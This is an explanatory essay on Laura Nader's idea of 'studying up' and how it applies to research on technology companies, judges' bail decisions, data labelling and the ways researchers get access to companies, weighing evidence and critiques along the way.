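# Studying up the technology industry: research on powerful companies and the independence of the researchers

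## What does it mean to study up?

Studying up is social research on people or institutions with more power than those researchers usually study, and often more than the researcher has. An example is studying the bank that holds the mortgage on a building instead of the tenants facing eviction from it. The phrase comes from Laura Nader, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose essay "Up the Anthropologist: Perspectives Gained from Studying Up" appeared in 1972 in *Reinventing Anthropology*, a collection by scholars who thought their discipline needed rebuilding. Researchers have since applied the idea to Wall Street, weapons laboratories and clinical trials, and more recently to the companies that build algorithms.

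Anthropologists work mainly by fieldwork. They spend months or years among a group of people, join in what the group does, and write up the result as an ethnography. Nader reviewed fieldwork in the United States and found plenty on the poor and on ethnic minorities, much less on the middle class, and hardly any first-hand work on the upper class. Research abroad was similarly uneven. *On Studying Up, Down, and Sideways* (González and Stryker, 2014) says that anthropologists had by then written hundreds of studies of foraging societies and very little on corporations, government agencies or the New York Stock Exchange. Nader herself had begun with a typical subject, writing her dissertation on law in two Zapotec villages in Mexico.

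### Three reasons to look up

Nader's case for changing this began with students. Berkeley in the 1960s was full of people angry about the Vietnam War, civil rights and the conduct of large corporations, yet many of the anthropology students among them were writing about subjects that stirred no such feeling. Nader thought the anger was useful because a student who is indignant about an institution will work to find out how it operates, and may ask questions that wouldn't occur to a detached observer. The obvious worry is that indignation will bias the research, but Nader replied that bias is already there. Findings may ideally be value-free, but "certainly the choice of subject for scientific inquiry is not." Someone who studies a band of hunter-gatherers instead of an investment bank has made a choice too. This answers the charge that studying up is uniquely political, but it doesn't show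 that an indignant researcher will read the evidence fairly.

Her second reason, scientific adequacy, is stronger because it should persuade even a reader with no political commitments. Anthropology claims to describe humankind. If it studies only people below a certain level of wealth and power, its theories will be wrong in a predictable direction. A researcher who has observed only poor people can find causes of poverty only among poor people. Nader also wondered whether fieldwork depended on the anthropologist having more power than the people studied, and whether that had shaped the discipline's theories.

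Nader's remedy was to reverse familiar questions. Social scientists asked why some people are poor, so she asked why other people are so rich and how anyone would explain the hoarding habits of well-off Americans. Development experts puzzled over peasants who would not change their ways, and she asked why nobody puzzled over a car industry that would not innovate. She proposed studying the colonizers instead of the colonized, and "the culture of affluence rather than the culture of poverty." The last phrase criticized the anthropologist Oscar Lewis's idea of a "culture of poverty", a set of values and habits that poor families supposedly hand down to their children. His idea was then a popular explanation of why they stayed poor.

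Nader's third reason was democratic. Citizens are supposed to be able to influence the institutions that govern their lives, but she thought most Americans had little idea how those institutions worked or where to complain. Anthropologists were good at describing unfamiliar systems to outsiders, so they could write ethnographies for the natives, meaning the public that has to deal with an insurance company or a federal agency. She opened the essay, later translated for Brazilian readers as *Para cima, Antropólogos* (2020), by writing that people's quality of life, and their lives themselves, depend on how well citizens understand those who control institutions.

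### The slum and the bank

The study of slums best shows how the method works. An ethnographer who studies only the people who live in a slum can describe their families, their gangs and their opinion of the police. With only this material to draw on, the ethnographer tends to explain the slum's existence by the residents' values.

Nader started instead with the institutions and people whose decisions shaped the slums. Banks and insurers marked out parts of the city where they would not lend or sell cover. Landlords bribed or pressured municipal officials, who then did not enforce building codes. She observed that slums are therefore technically illegal. If cities enforced their own codes, the slums would either stop being slums or need a new name that identified them as a product of white-collar crime. Transport routes had also left districts such as Watts, in Los Angeles, nearly cut off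 from the rest of the city. The courts had no cheap, quick way to settle the small disputes that matter to poor people, so poor people encountered the law mostly as defendants.

The place is the same in both accounts, but the causes differ, and so do the possible remedies. The first account might call for social workers, and the second for building inspectors or an audit of the bank's lending.

Nader used the example of the slum to argue about where researchers should look. She did not measure how much of any neighbourhood's decay came from lending, from corrupt inspection or from anything its residents did, so the example does not show that residents' habits play no part. It does show that a study confined to the residents cannot establish what caused the decay, because it cannot rule the bank in or out as a cause.

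### Up, down and sideways

A study of the bank alone would therefore be no better, as Nader said. It would describe a lending policy but miss how the policy affects a street's residents. Nader wanted researchers to study the powerful as well as the poor. To find out whether some feature of poor families' lives comes from their being exploited, a researcher has to compare families at several levels of society.

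She later called this approach the vertical slice, which means following one problem through every layer that contributes to it. Her example, in a 1980 article, was a child's shirt that catches fire easily. The parents who bought it are at the bottom of the slice, with the manufacturer, the Washington lobbyists and the regulators above them. Treating a burn from the shirt as a household accident would leave out most of its causes.

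Nader tried the approach herself when the National Academy of Sciences invited her onto a committee on nuclear and alternative energy. She watched how the physicists and engineers worked and talked, and compared this with how ordinary people used energy. By González and Stryker's account, she reported standardized thinking, a taste for complicated and expensive technology, and "an absolute taboo on the word solar." One risk specialist suggested that if cars and household appliances became safer, the country could afford a nuclear disaster. Nader argued that more efficient cars and appliances might remove the need for nuclear power. In *Contrarian Anthropology* (2018), a selection of her essays, she recalls that dozens of laboratory heads, physics professors and Nobel laureates wrote to her afterwards about self-censorship and overspecialization in their own workplaces. The letters make it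 hard to dismiss her description as an outsider's misunderstanding, but they don't show how common the problem was, because people who disagreed had less reason to write.

### The obstacles she foresaw

The later part of the 1972 essay deals with objections, most of which Nader had already heard from students and colleagues.

The most common objection was about *access*. Powerful people don't want a researcher around, are busy, are scattered over many places, and can retaliate. Nader replied that anthropologists had always had trouble getting access, yet had won the trust of extremely hostile communities abroad, so it was odd for them to be timid at home. She added that public agencies have legal duties to disclose information. Her answer on access is her weakest. Such disclosure laws are much less useful for studying a private company. And if fieldwork has depended on the anthropologist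 having more power than the people studied, as she herself suspected, then success in a colonized village is weak evidence that an anthropologist would succeed in a boardroom.

Anthropologists' attitudes were another barrier. They tend to study people they like, and they tend to like the underdog. Nader thought the profession had mistaken this preference for a principle. When two Berkeley graduate students joined two Harvard law students to study Covington & Burling, a powerful Washington law firm, the project caused a furor among the faculty. Several of Nader's colleagues felt that power was not a fit subject, and her department cut off the students' funding over her protest.

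On *ethics*, she separated private lives from public functions. Anthropologists had developed their rules to protect private individuals, often in countries where the researcher was a guest. Nader doubted that the same rules should automatically shield an organization whose decisions affect millions of people. This leaves much unresolved, because an organization consists of individuals, some junior and easy to identify. Decades later, the anthropologist Elise Edwards observed that most discussion of ethics in the field still assumed that the researcher was the stronger party. Daniel Souleles, who studied private equity firms, and others have since explored the question further.

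The last obstacle was *method*. Anthropologists prize participant observation, in which the researcher lives and works alongside the people under study, but a law firm is unlikely to allow it. Nader advised anthropologists to value it less and make more use of interviews, documents and memoirs. Hugh Gusterson, an ethnographer of nuclear weapons scientists, reached a similar view in 1997. According to *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping* (Rubinstein, 1998), Gusterson thought that anthropologists who study up may have to abandon participant observation or make it secondary, and work across many sites, some of them virtual.

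### How anthropologists judged the programme

*Reinventing Anthropology* had mixed reviews, some hostile. One complaint was that it promoted "muckraking anthropology." Nader's chapter fared better than most. One reviewer thought it would be far more useful than the other chapters to anyone who wanted to do reinvented anthropology "rather than merely talk about it."

George Marcus, who was himself studying elites in the 1970s and 1980s, disliked the phrase "studying up" because it suggested that research on the powerful was a way to compensate for all the research on the dominated, and also a way of "getting the goods" on elites. González and Stryker answer that Marcus mistook a proposal to study connections between the powerful and everyone else for a proposal to study elites. They are right about the text, but the slogan has also shaped how people understood the idea. By González and Stryker's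 own account, many anthropologists have taken it to mean only research on elites. Some have used it to help organizations such as General Motors and the Department of Defense run more efficiently, which is nearly the opposite of what Nader wanted. The metaphor has also spread, and a chapter title in Hannerz (2010), a book on anthropology, lists studying down, up, sideways, through, backward and forward, among other directions.

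González and Stryker say that anthropologists have thoroughly absorbed Nader's programme, and they can point to Karen Ho's ethnography of Wall Street, Gillian Tett's account of the J.P. Morgan bankers who devised risky new financial products, and Gusterson's work on weapons scientists. Nader also named Tett and Gusterson when she was asked about anthropologists and power in Allegra Lab's *Think Like an Anthropologist* (2013). Edwards, writing almost forty years after Nader's essay, judged that research on power holders was still only a small fraction of ethnography. Both can be true, since a few dozen well-known books are a small share of a large discipline. González is not a neutral judge, having known Nader for thirty years, as González (2021) recounts in *Encounters with an Anthropologist*. Edwards's assessment is more relevant to Nader's 1972 complaint, which was about the share of research,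 and it suggests that the imbalance largely survived.

Other critics focused on the researcher. *Some final thoughts on studying…up? over? sideways?* (2011), on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, discusses the worry that researchers may be seduced by power, particularly by the chance to influence policy. Access is also unequal. *Studying Up from the Margins in a white‐supremacist‐cis‐hetero‐patriarchal‐capitalist culture* describes how a medical anthropologist, as a graduate student, got into a clinical trial on diet and exercise in pregnancy by joining its staff without pay. The trial needed someone who spoke Spanish and had research experience, and its lead scientist specified in writing what the anthropologist could and could not write about. Established professors at famous universities have easier routes, through alumni events and personal introductions. The article concludes that "no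 one should have to be this 'lucky' to study up."

### Four more terms

That unpaid job is an example of *positionality*, a researcher's own place in the social relations under study. The term comes from anthropology and sociology, where it often covers race, class and gender. *Transparent qualitative model-building in high-stakes digital governance* (2026), a protocol for research on elections, extends it to institutional affiliations, gatekeepers and dependencies. Here it also covers a researcher's employer, funder and career interests. A nurse who writes about the hospital where she works has a position in this sense, because she knows things no visitor could find out and depends on the hospital for her wages.

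A *conflict of interest* is narrower. It is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. A father who referees his daughter's football match has one even if he gets every decision right. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* makes the point that a conflict requires only the potential for biased behaviour, so the phrase is not an accusation, though people often hear it as one. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that some interests, such as curiosity about a topic or a job at a university, are part of being a scientist and are not conflicts.

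*Data ethics* is research on the moral and social questions that arise when organizations collect data and build automated systems. It includes AI ethics and work on whether algorithms treat people fairly. *What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016) divides the subject into data, algorithms and practices. A supermarket loyalty card raises questions about all three. The question about data is whether the shop may keep a record of everything a customer buys. The question about algorithms is whether its software may infer from the record that she is pregnant. The question about practices is what a programmer should do when told to build that software.

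Companies have a stake in the answers, so research on them is open to *corporate capture*, in which a field or institution that should scrutinize companies comes to serve their interests. For example, a local newspaper that depends on advertisements from car dealers might gradually stop printing stories about faulty cars, even if no dealer ever asked it to. Most writing on capture concerns governments. International IDEA's *State capture* describes public institutions that use their powers for private gain at the public's expense. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, notes that social scientists have struggled to define the processes behind capture and to identify them empirically. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) nonetheless maintains that industry manipulation of research on information technology is "already well underway." Showing this requires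 evidence that company funding changes what researchers study, find or publish, not just that companies fund research.

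## Why make technology companies the object of research?

The case for studying technology companies extends Nader's case for studying banks and regulators. It has three premises:

1. A few companies make decisions that shape many people's lives.
2. What the public knows about those decisions depends largely on what the companies disclose.
3. Research confined to flaws in data or models leaves the decisions themselves unexamined.

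If these hold, some research should study the companies themselves. This doesn't imply that the companies behave badly, or that anyone should stop testing their products.

A single decision by a technology company can affect many people. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) describes how, in 2015, the software enforcing Facebook's "real name" policy rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users and cancelled their accounts. It flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters. A few companies also control much of what others need to build such software. According to *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024), even the leading free tools for machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, depend on Meta, Google and Nvidia. People without powerful hardware have to rent it, often from Amazon or Google.

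A bad decision would do the most damage at the largest companies, but the worst decisions don't necessarily happen there. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how organizations escape responsibility for AI systems, reports that the pressure to put speed and profit ahead of accountability is especially strong in smaller firms. An AI researcher interviewed for the study said that startups don't really care, because the market usually watches the large organizations.

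The premise about disclosure concerns an imbalance of information, since outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to tell them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats this imbalance as one of the main obstacles to holding AI makers to account, and argues that neither market pressure nor the law is strong enough to do so reliably. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, add that competing companies may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limits on outside access make this easier. Companies commonly defend those limits on grounds of trade secrecy, privacy and security, sometimes with good reason. A temptation to mislead isn't evidence that any company did, but the premise requires only that outsiders often can't check what companies say.

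Researchers disagree most about the last premise. Someone who treats the real-name episode as a problem of biased data will find too few Indigenous names among the examples and recommend adding more. Miceli and colleagues say that this approach "is not wrong" but leaves open what a real name is, who decides, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all. Better data would have made the software enforce the policy more evenly, but would not have explained why the company wanted it. A bias study that also interviewed the people who wrote the policy would escape this criticism. *From access and transparency to refusal* (2023) argues similarly that, in automated public services, remedies focused on access and transparency can misidentify the source of the harm.

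### From the risk score to the judge

In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) applied Nader's idea to algorithmic fairness, the part of data ethics that examines whether automated decisions treat people equitably. They thought the field relied on a narrow set of computational and legal methods and rarely examined its own premises. They used American criminal courts as their example.

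After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge may set bail, money the defendant must put up to leave jail. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Supporters hoped that more objective scores would lead judges to jail fewer people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness mostly asked whether the scores were accurate and free of racial bias.

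*Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) describes how Barabas's team planned a platform in 2016 on which court administrators could audit pretrial risk scores, and invited community organizers to help design it. The organizers refused. They thought the main problem was not inaccuracy but that the tools modelled only the supposed risk from people awaiting trial and revealed nothing about a punitive courtroom culture. They pointed out that the same court data could show how judges made their decisions, and the team changed its project.

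Researchers had good reasons to look at the judges. Barabas notes that the law makes pretrial detention an exception, that judges increasingly depart from this rule, and that risk scores have had little effect on their decisions. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) later interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically, to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. Even a perfectly fair score does little for a defendant if the judge sets it aside, and an audit of the score alone would miss this.

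### A model of judges' failures

Standard pretrial tools predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court, whereas the team's model predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the Constitution. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, the team's description of its method, defines a failure as any bail decision that leaves a person detained for more than 48 hours.

The threshold comes from local procedure. A judge had to make the initial bail decision within 24 hours of the arrest, and had to review it if the defendant was still in jail 24 hours later, unable to pay. The team counts a decision as a failure if the defendant is still in jail because of the money after the review is due. The team reasons that the judge has then detained the defendant on unaffordable bail without due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees.

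The team had obtained the court records for an earlier study of trends in bail decisions. The state had decided that letting researchers use its data to study judges was too politically risky, so that study was on pause, and the team reused the records for the model. Courts collect personal details about defendants but not judges, so the researchers searched the web by hand for each judge's age, marital status and education. They wanted to see whether such details would predict judges' conduct as well as they predict defendants'.

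After removing invalid records and outliers, the researchers looked for the most predictive details using a chi-squared test, which checks whether two things occur together more often than chance would explain. They then tried several kinds of model. The best was a stochastic boosting machine, which adds together many simple models, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. HunchLab, a predictive policing product, used the same type of model.

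The team reports a score of 79% on a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real failures that a model catches against its share of false alarms, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure.

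An AUC of 79% means that, given one randomly chosen decision that led to more than 48 hours in jail and one that didn't, the model would rank the pair correctly about 79% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and perfect ranking would give 100%.

The team called this a substantial improvement on existing tools, citing an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS, a widely studied risk assessment, and an AUC of 66.4% for another, the Public Safety Assessment. But the team's own 79% is an AUC, which can't be meaningfully compared with an accuracy figure. Accuracy is the share of cases a tool classifies correctly at one threshold, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If 80 of 100 defendants are released within 48 hours, a model that always predicts release is 80% accurate, but its AUC is 50%, no better than chance. Teaching slides from the Santa Fe Institute put the AUC of COMPAS at 69%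 to 71%, which would shrink the apparent gap from 14 points to between 8 and 10.

Even two AUC figures are hard to compare when the tasks differ. The COMPAS data in those slides record arrests over two years, whereas the judge model predicts what happens within days, to different people in a different place. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain well isn't necessarily better than one who predicts next month's less well. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that pretrial datasets can contain many measurement errors, so even a good result on one of them may mean little.

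That warning applies to the judge model too, since it also relies on court records. The model's label counts continued detention as proof that bail was unaffordable and that the judge broke the law, although no court had ruled on those cases. A defendant might also stay in jail because another county wants to hold him. The 79% doesn't show that judges' habits cause the detentions either, because much of the prediction could be based on details of the charge or the defendant. To separate the judge's influence from those details, a researcher would have to compare judges who hear similar cases. The team's description also omits the number of judges and cases, and whether the 79% came from decisions that weren't used to develop the model.

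MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the model a "speculative project". The model works better as a demonstration than as a tool for courts, because it shows that records used to score defendants can also be used to score officials. Anyone who thinks it unfair to call a judge a constitutional risk partly because of age and marital status has reason to ask whether it is fair to treat defendants that way. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) later tried the same reversal in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, which models the risk that the federal sentencing system poses to defendants. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization that took part, wanted to find out whether algorithms could help people caught up in the legal system instead of those who hold power over them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, considers the strengths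 and biases of human judges alongside the performance of the tools.

### Can the method move from courts to companies?

Courts are comparatively easy to study up. A judge is a named official who makes separate decisions under a published legal standard, and court data are legally public, although volunteers for groups such as Court Watch NYC have to sit in courtrooms and write down what the courts won't readily release. A company's decision to change how it ranks search results is harder to study because many people may share in making it, it may break no law, and the company owns the record.

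The court project shows that researchers can turn a question about the people being judged into one about the people judging them. It provides no evidence about how any company behaves, and it doesn't show that the necessary data will exist or be available. The paused study is discouraging about access to data, because if a state with public duties withdrew when the questions turned to its judges, a private company could do the same with less embarrassment.

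Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, studied Google's search by image, which takes a picture and returns a label for it. They thought the ideal study would investigate how the product's designers, engineers and owners had conceived it, but judged this infeasible because the system was so opaque, so they tested its output instead. They submitted 24,100 photographs of faces, each in two formats, and analysed the labels. White men received richer and more positive descriptions, while women and non-white people received simpler and more stereotyped ones. The researchers also submitted pictures of technology industry leaders, so that people with the power to change the software became its objects.

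This is useful evidence about the product, but drawing conclusions about the company from it requires a theory. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya borrowed the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people reproduce the culture that formed them, and applied it to the algorithm as if it were a person. On this view, sexist labels reflect the attitudes of designers and owners as well as the training data. But the same labels might instead come from captions on the web that nobody at Google examined. These are different failures, with different people responsible, and researchers can't distinguish them by testing the output. They would need to know what happened inside the company.

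### Bias and power

Miceli and colleagues apply the argument to the data used to train machine-learning systems. Researchers commonly define data bias as a systematic distortion that appears when they compare one dataset with a reference dataset. Miceli and colleagues object that this definition presupposes a correct version of the data. Someone had to choose the categories, the examples and the purpose, and those choices reflect who was in a position to make them, so researchers who study power examine that person or organization.

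Miceli and colleagues illustrate the difference with Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. If the problem is bias, the obvious remedy is to add more varied faces to the data. Miceli and colleagues ask where those faces would come from, who would sort them, and whether people whom the police already watch closely would benefit from software that recognizes them better. Even a face-recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone can be dangerous in the hands of an oppressive government.

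Their best example is the work of labelling the images or sentences from which a system will learn. Companies often pay outside workers to do this, and much research treats these workers' opinions as a source of error to control. Miceli and colleagues interviewed such workers in Argentina and Venezuela. Those in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. One Venezuelan, a retired woman named Melba, labelled data to supplement a monthly pension worth about one US dollar. Many were proud of the work, and some preferred it to alternatives such as leaving the country to find farm work. They had little room to impose their own views, because managers and clients set the instructions and a platform could ban anyone who didn't follow them.

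If so, researchers who study labellers' prejudices are studying the wrong people, much as Nader thought researchers who studied slum residents' values were. Miceli and colleagues recommend also studying the companies that order the data: what they want, which priorities they build into the tasks, and how their demands affect working conditions. They also want a dataset's documentation to record this history as well as the dataset's contents. Their piece is a commentary, though, and the interviews are better evidence of dependence than of its effect on the data. They don't show how many doubtful labels came from a client's instructions and how many from a worker's own opinion.

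### Criticism as a decoy

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical claim that much criticism of AI helps the companies it is meant to restrain. They presented the paper that June at the main conference on algorithmic fairness.

Vertesi and colleagues want to study what they call the "Project of AI", a network of companies, investors, chips, data centres and political connections that is larger than any one company. They approach it through political economy, the study of how politics, markets and society shape one another. Following the communication scholar Manuel Castells, they hold that the greatest power is the ability to arrange such a network to one's own advantage. Microsoft, for example, is both OpenAI's partner and its rival. Large cloud providers invest in or buy companies at every level of the industry, and newcomers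 depend on them for computing power and capital. Even a famous chief executive answers to a board that often includes the company's investors, so Vertesi and colleagues doubt that pressure on one person or firm would change much.

A decoy, in their sense, is an activity or debate that draws attention to the technology while this network grows. They describe five:

- The *ontological* decoy is the argument over what AI really is. Vagueness suits companies because they can attract money by attaching the label to almost anything.
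- The *inevitability* decoy is the belief that a particular future is coming anyway, which makes risky investments look necessary.
- The *disruption* decoy is the debate about how many jobs AI will change or eliminate. It diverts attention from ordinary corporate restructuring, the movement of work abroad and the concentration of wealth.
- The *safety* decoy treats safety as a matter of technical details or of preventing human extinction, and presents AI companies as the best people to handle it.
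- The *regulatory* decoy appears when powerful companies ask for rules that would strengthen their own position. Vertesi and colleagues cite the request that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to US senators in 2023 for an agency to license AI developers.

Some of these decoys are deliberate, and well-meaning critics create others. boyd (2026) writes in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* that accountability won't come from "futzing with the technical affordances", meaning the product's features.

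The alternative is to follow money, materials and labour. Vertesi and colleagues suggest studying how investors and boards direct technical work, and how data and jobs move between countries. They illustrate this by comparing two European laws. The AI Act regulates systems, and in many cases relies on firms to assess the risks of their own products. The Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant companies, which it calls gatekeepers, can deal with others. They think the Digital Markets Act comes closer to the source of the power, though like the AI Act it aims to help European companies compete rather than question whether AI should spread.

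The paper is theoretical and illustrates its claims without testing them. It is weakest when it plays down what AI can do and treats the systems as incidental to the deals around them. What the systems can do is a large part of why customers pay, investors invest and governments take an interest, so nobody can explain the network's power without examining the technology. A company may also profit from warnings about extinction or mass unemployment even if the danger is real, so showing who benefits from a warning doesn't show that it is wrong.

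### What research on bias does better

Researchers who work on bias have a strong reply to these arguments. Buolamwini and Gebru's test measured error rates for named products. A company can try to reduce its product's error rates, and anyone can repeat the test to see whether it succeeded. Studies of power have no agreed measure of progress. They also help people more slowly, since someone whose account Facebook has just cancelled needs the account back more than an analysis of who controls Facebook.

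The critics concede much of this. Miceli and colleagues accept that removing bias sometimes reduces harm. Balch thinks that repairing algorithms doesn't change economic power over them, but still calls such repairs important. Vertesi and colleagues describe biased algorithms as causing "reprehensible harms" and say that they don't want to denigrate work on them. The critics mostly disagree with bias researchers about what such work leaves out, and whether its success makes the omission harder to notice.

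One answer to the argument from measurement is that record keepers decide what others can measure. While Barabas's team was negotiating for access to a state's court data, an official suggested using the data to evaluate electronic monitoring of defendants. The team consulted James Kilgore, a researcher and campaigner against such monitoring. Kilgore pointed to a widely cited study that had adjusted for 122 variables but not for employment, access to housing or the strictness of the supervising officer, which most analysts and former prisoners regard as the main influences on whether someone reoffends. Adjusting for many variables does not make up for missing the important ones because the institution under study never recorded them. The team declined the project, even though accepting might have helped it get the data it wanted.

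Barabas also doubts that measuring a harm does much to end it, since officials often demand far more proof to abolish a punitive policy than they did to introduce it. This may be true, but officials who ignore a measurement of the harm to defendants can also ignore a risk score that rates judges. The doubt is therefore a reason not to expect too much from evidence, and gives no reason to prefer studying up to research on bias.

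### Does a focus on power assume its conclusion?

Someone who looks for domination will probably find it, and some of this literature makes that easy. Balch uses a framework from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in which an arrangement is just when social power, meaning people's capacity for voluntary collective action, prevails over the state and over money. Balch finds that economic power prevails and concludes that the arrangement is unjust. The paper also contains separate evidence of discrimination, but the inference from ownership to injustice depends largely on the framework.

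In Vertesi and colleagues' account of decoys, companies can serve the Project of AI by resisting regulation or by requesting it. Critics can serve it by debating what AI is, and even by bringing affected communities into its design. If every response counts as support, it is hard to say what observation would show that an activity was *not* a decoy. The claim would be easier to assess if it came with a prediction, for instance that companies heavily criticized for biased products face fewer antitrust cases than similar companies that avoid such criticism.

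Defenders can reply that every study starts with assumptions. Research on bias assumes that a correct label exists, and nobody thinks this makes all its findings worthless. Choosing whom to study also doesn't determine what the study finds. If the judge model's AUC had been near 50%, the team would have had no grounds for saying that long detentions followed a pattern its data could capture.

This defence works only for studies that could have found the opposite. Research on data work could meet that standard quite easily by giving the same workers the same images under two different clients' instructions. If the labels change with the instructions, the clients are shaping the data. If the labels vary mainly from one worker to another, the bias researchers were right to focus on individual workers.

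## How can a company be studied when it controls access?

A researcher would need the instructions that two clients gave their labellers to run the experiment on data work, and the clients decide who sees them. Most research on a company has some version of this problem, because the company chooses who enters its offices, which employees may talk, which documents it publishes and what outsiders can download.

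Researchers can negotiate fieldwork with the company, talk to people away from the office, read documents, or collect data from the product and its users. A company can obstruct each of these, but seldom all of them, because it doesn't control everyone involved. For example, a court can order it to hand over emails, and a user can show a researcher her own feed.

### Fieldwork with permission

Caitlin Petre, a sociologist, observed work at Chartbeat, a company whose software shows news editors how many people are reading each article. In the Tow Center's *A Note on Access*, she describes the terms with unusual precision. Chartbeat let her in on the condition that she not share its clients' names or data, and that the company could review every direct quotation and transcribed anecdote from her time in the office. Petre submitted 29 excerpts. Chartbeat left 24 unaltered, removed two and cut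 a line or phrase from three.

Chartbeat changed about one excerpt in six. Petre judged that none of the edits substantially changed how she presented her findings, and the company saw none of her analysis in advance. Readers can't see what was cut, so they have to rely on her judgment, but the count she published lets them know roughly how much the company changed. The count doesn't cover what employees kept to themselves because management might read it, or what a researcher in this position might decide not to submit, and those omissions could be larger than the five edits.

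The project also shows how access can distort a comparison. Gawker, an online publisher, let Petre use anything she saw or heard unless an interviewee asked to go off the record. At *The New York Times* she interviewed individual staff but couldn't observe the newsroom. If journalists at the two places seemed to treat the figures differently, part of the reason might be that she watched one group at work and only heard the other describe its work.

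Many companies never get as far as setting conditions. Monahan and Fisher, in *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, draw on years of getting into drug-trial companies and "fusion centers", where US security agencies pool intelligence. The organizations that resisted seldom refused outright. They said it wasn't a good time or someone else had to decide, and when the researchers offered to come on any date, the organizations postponed indefinitely. Fisher couldn't get past one corporation's switchboard until she found an advertisement with a photograph of its vice presidents and could ask for the right one by name. Trade conferences also helped, because salespeople who have to stand at a booth all day will usually talk to anyone who stops.

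The wording of a request also matters. Academics use "ethics" as the name of a subject, but a company may take it as an accusation, so Fisher asks drug-trial companies about routine practices such as informed consent. Monahan asks about data sharing and avoids the word "privacy". Both researchers argue that these terms convey the purpose of the research more directly. The terms also make it less obvious that the answers may end up in a critical article.

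Once a company is interested, its lawyers may want a nondisclosure agreement. They often offer the standard form they use with clients, which can hinder the research. Some companies also ask to review the manuscript. Monahan and Fisher have never agreed to this, and they advise researchers who do to set a deadline for comments and let the company request changes only for accuracy. Chartbeat exceeded that limit because it could delete Petre's quotations, though it had no power over her analysis.

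A researcher can also get in by taking a job. Kneese (2023), in *Observers Observed*, describes anthropologists who worked for Xerox, Intel and Microsoft, some of whom treated their own workplace as a field site. An employee sees things that no visitor would, but may be far from the important decisions. Kneese, who also worked in the industry, says that ethics and responsible-AI teams are often marginal and don't necessarily have a say in which products ship. The company can end the fieldwork by ending the job, and many companies regard ethnographers as expendable when money is short. Joining a company to study it in secret is even riskier. Monahan and Fisher warn that the company will probably find out, may sue, and may refuse access to all later researchers.

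Fieldwork inside a company can show how people there understand their work, what they argue about and which pressures they respond to, but not how common any of this is elsewhere. The companies that grant researchers access are unlikely to be typical.

### Fieldwork from outside

Gusterson couldn't observe nuclear weapons scientists in their laboratories, so he got to know them outside work. He joined their churches and hiking groups, drank in the same bars and befriended some of them. He also read activists' accounts, press coverage and specialized journals. He called this mix of methods "polymorphous engagement".

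Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studies the makers of recommendation software, adapted the idea to technology companies in a 2017 article, *Algorithms as Culture*, and called it "scavenging". He compared engineers' off-the-record gossip with press releases and the engineers' social media posts. Conference hallways were useful because people from rival companies talked there, each working around a different confidentiality agreement. Some interviewees kept to their company's official account, while others stopped doing so after several conversations.

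Seaver argues that corporate secrecy mostly protects the exact configuration of an algorithm at one moment. A researcher who wants to know how engineers think about their users doesn't need that configuration. He also advises researchers to record how they obtained each piece of information and what blocked them, because the barriers are evidence too. This is a good habit, though it's easy to read too much into a barrier. A nondisclosure agreement may show what a company fears, or it may just be a standard form its lawyers use.

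Scavenging is a poor way to establish the details of a specific accusation, such as who ordered a change to a ranking system, when, and why. Several engineers who agree may all be repeating the same rumour, and those who talk may have a grievance or a reputation to build. A company can't prevent every informal conversation between its staff and researchers, but it can bind staff with nondisclosure agreements and punish someone who talks to deter the others.

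### Filings, court records and leaks

Documents are better for specific claims because they include dates and names. The law requires some of them, such as listed companies' reports to their shareholders. The largest online services in the European Union must also publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these EU documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the documents in a public library that an AI assistant can search, with a page reference for each passage.

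A researcher can use such a library to check whether a company stopped mentioning a risk from one year to the next, or whether its auditor objected to something that a rival's auditor accepted. But the company writes its own risk assessment and pays the auditor. The reports are good evidence of what a company will state formally, but weaker evidence of what its staff believe.

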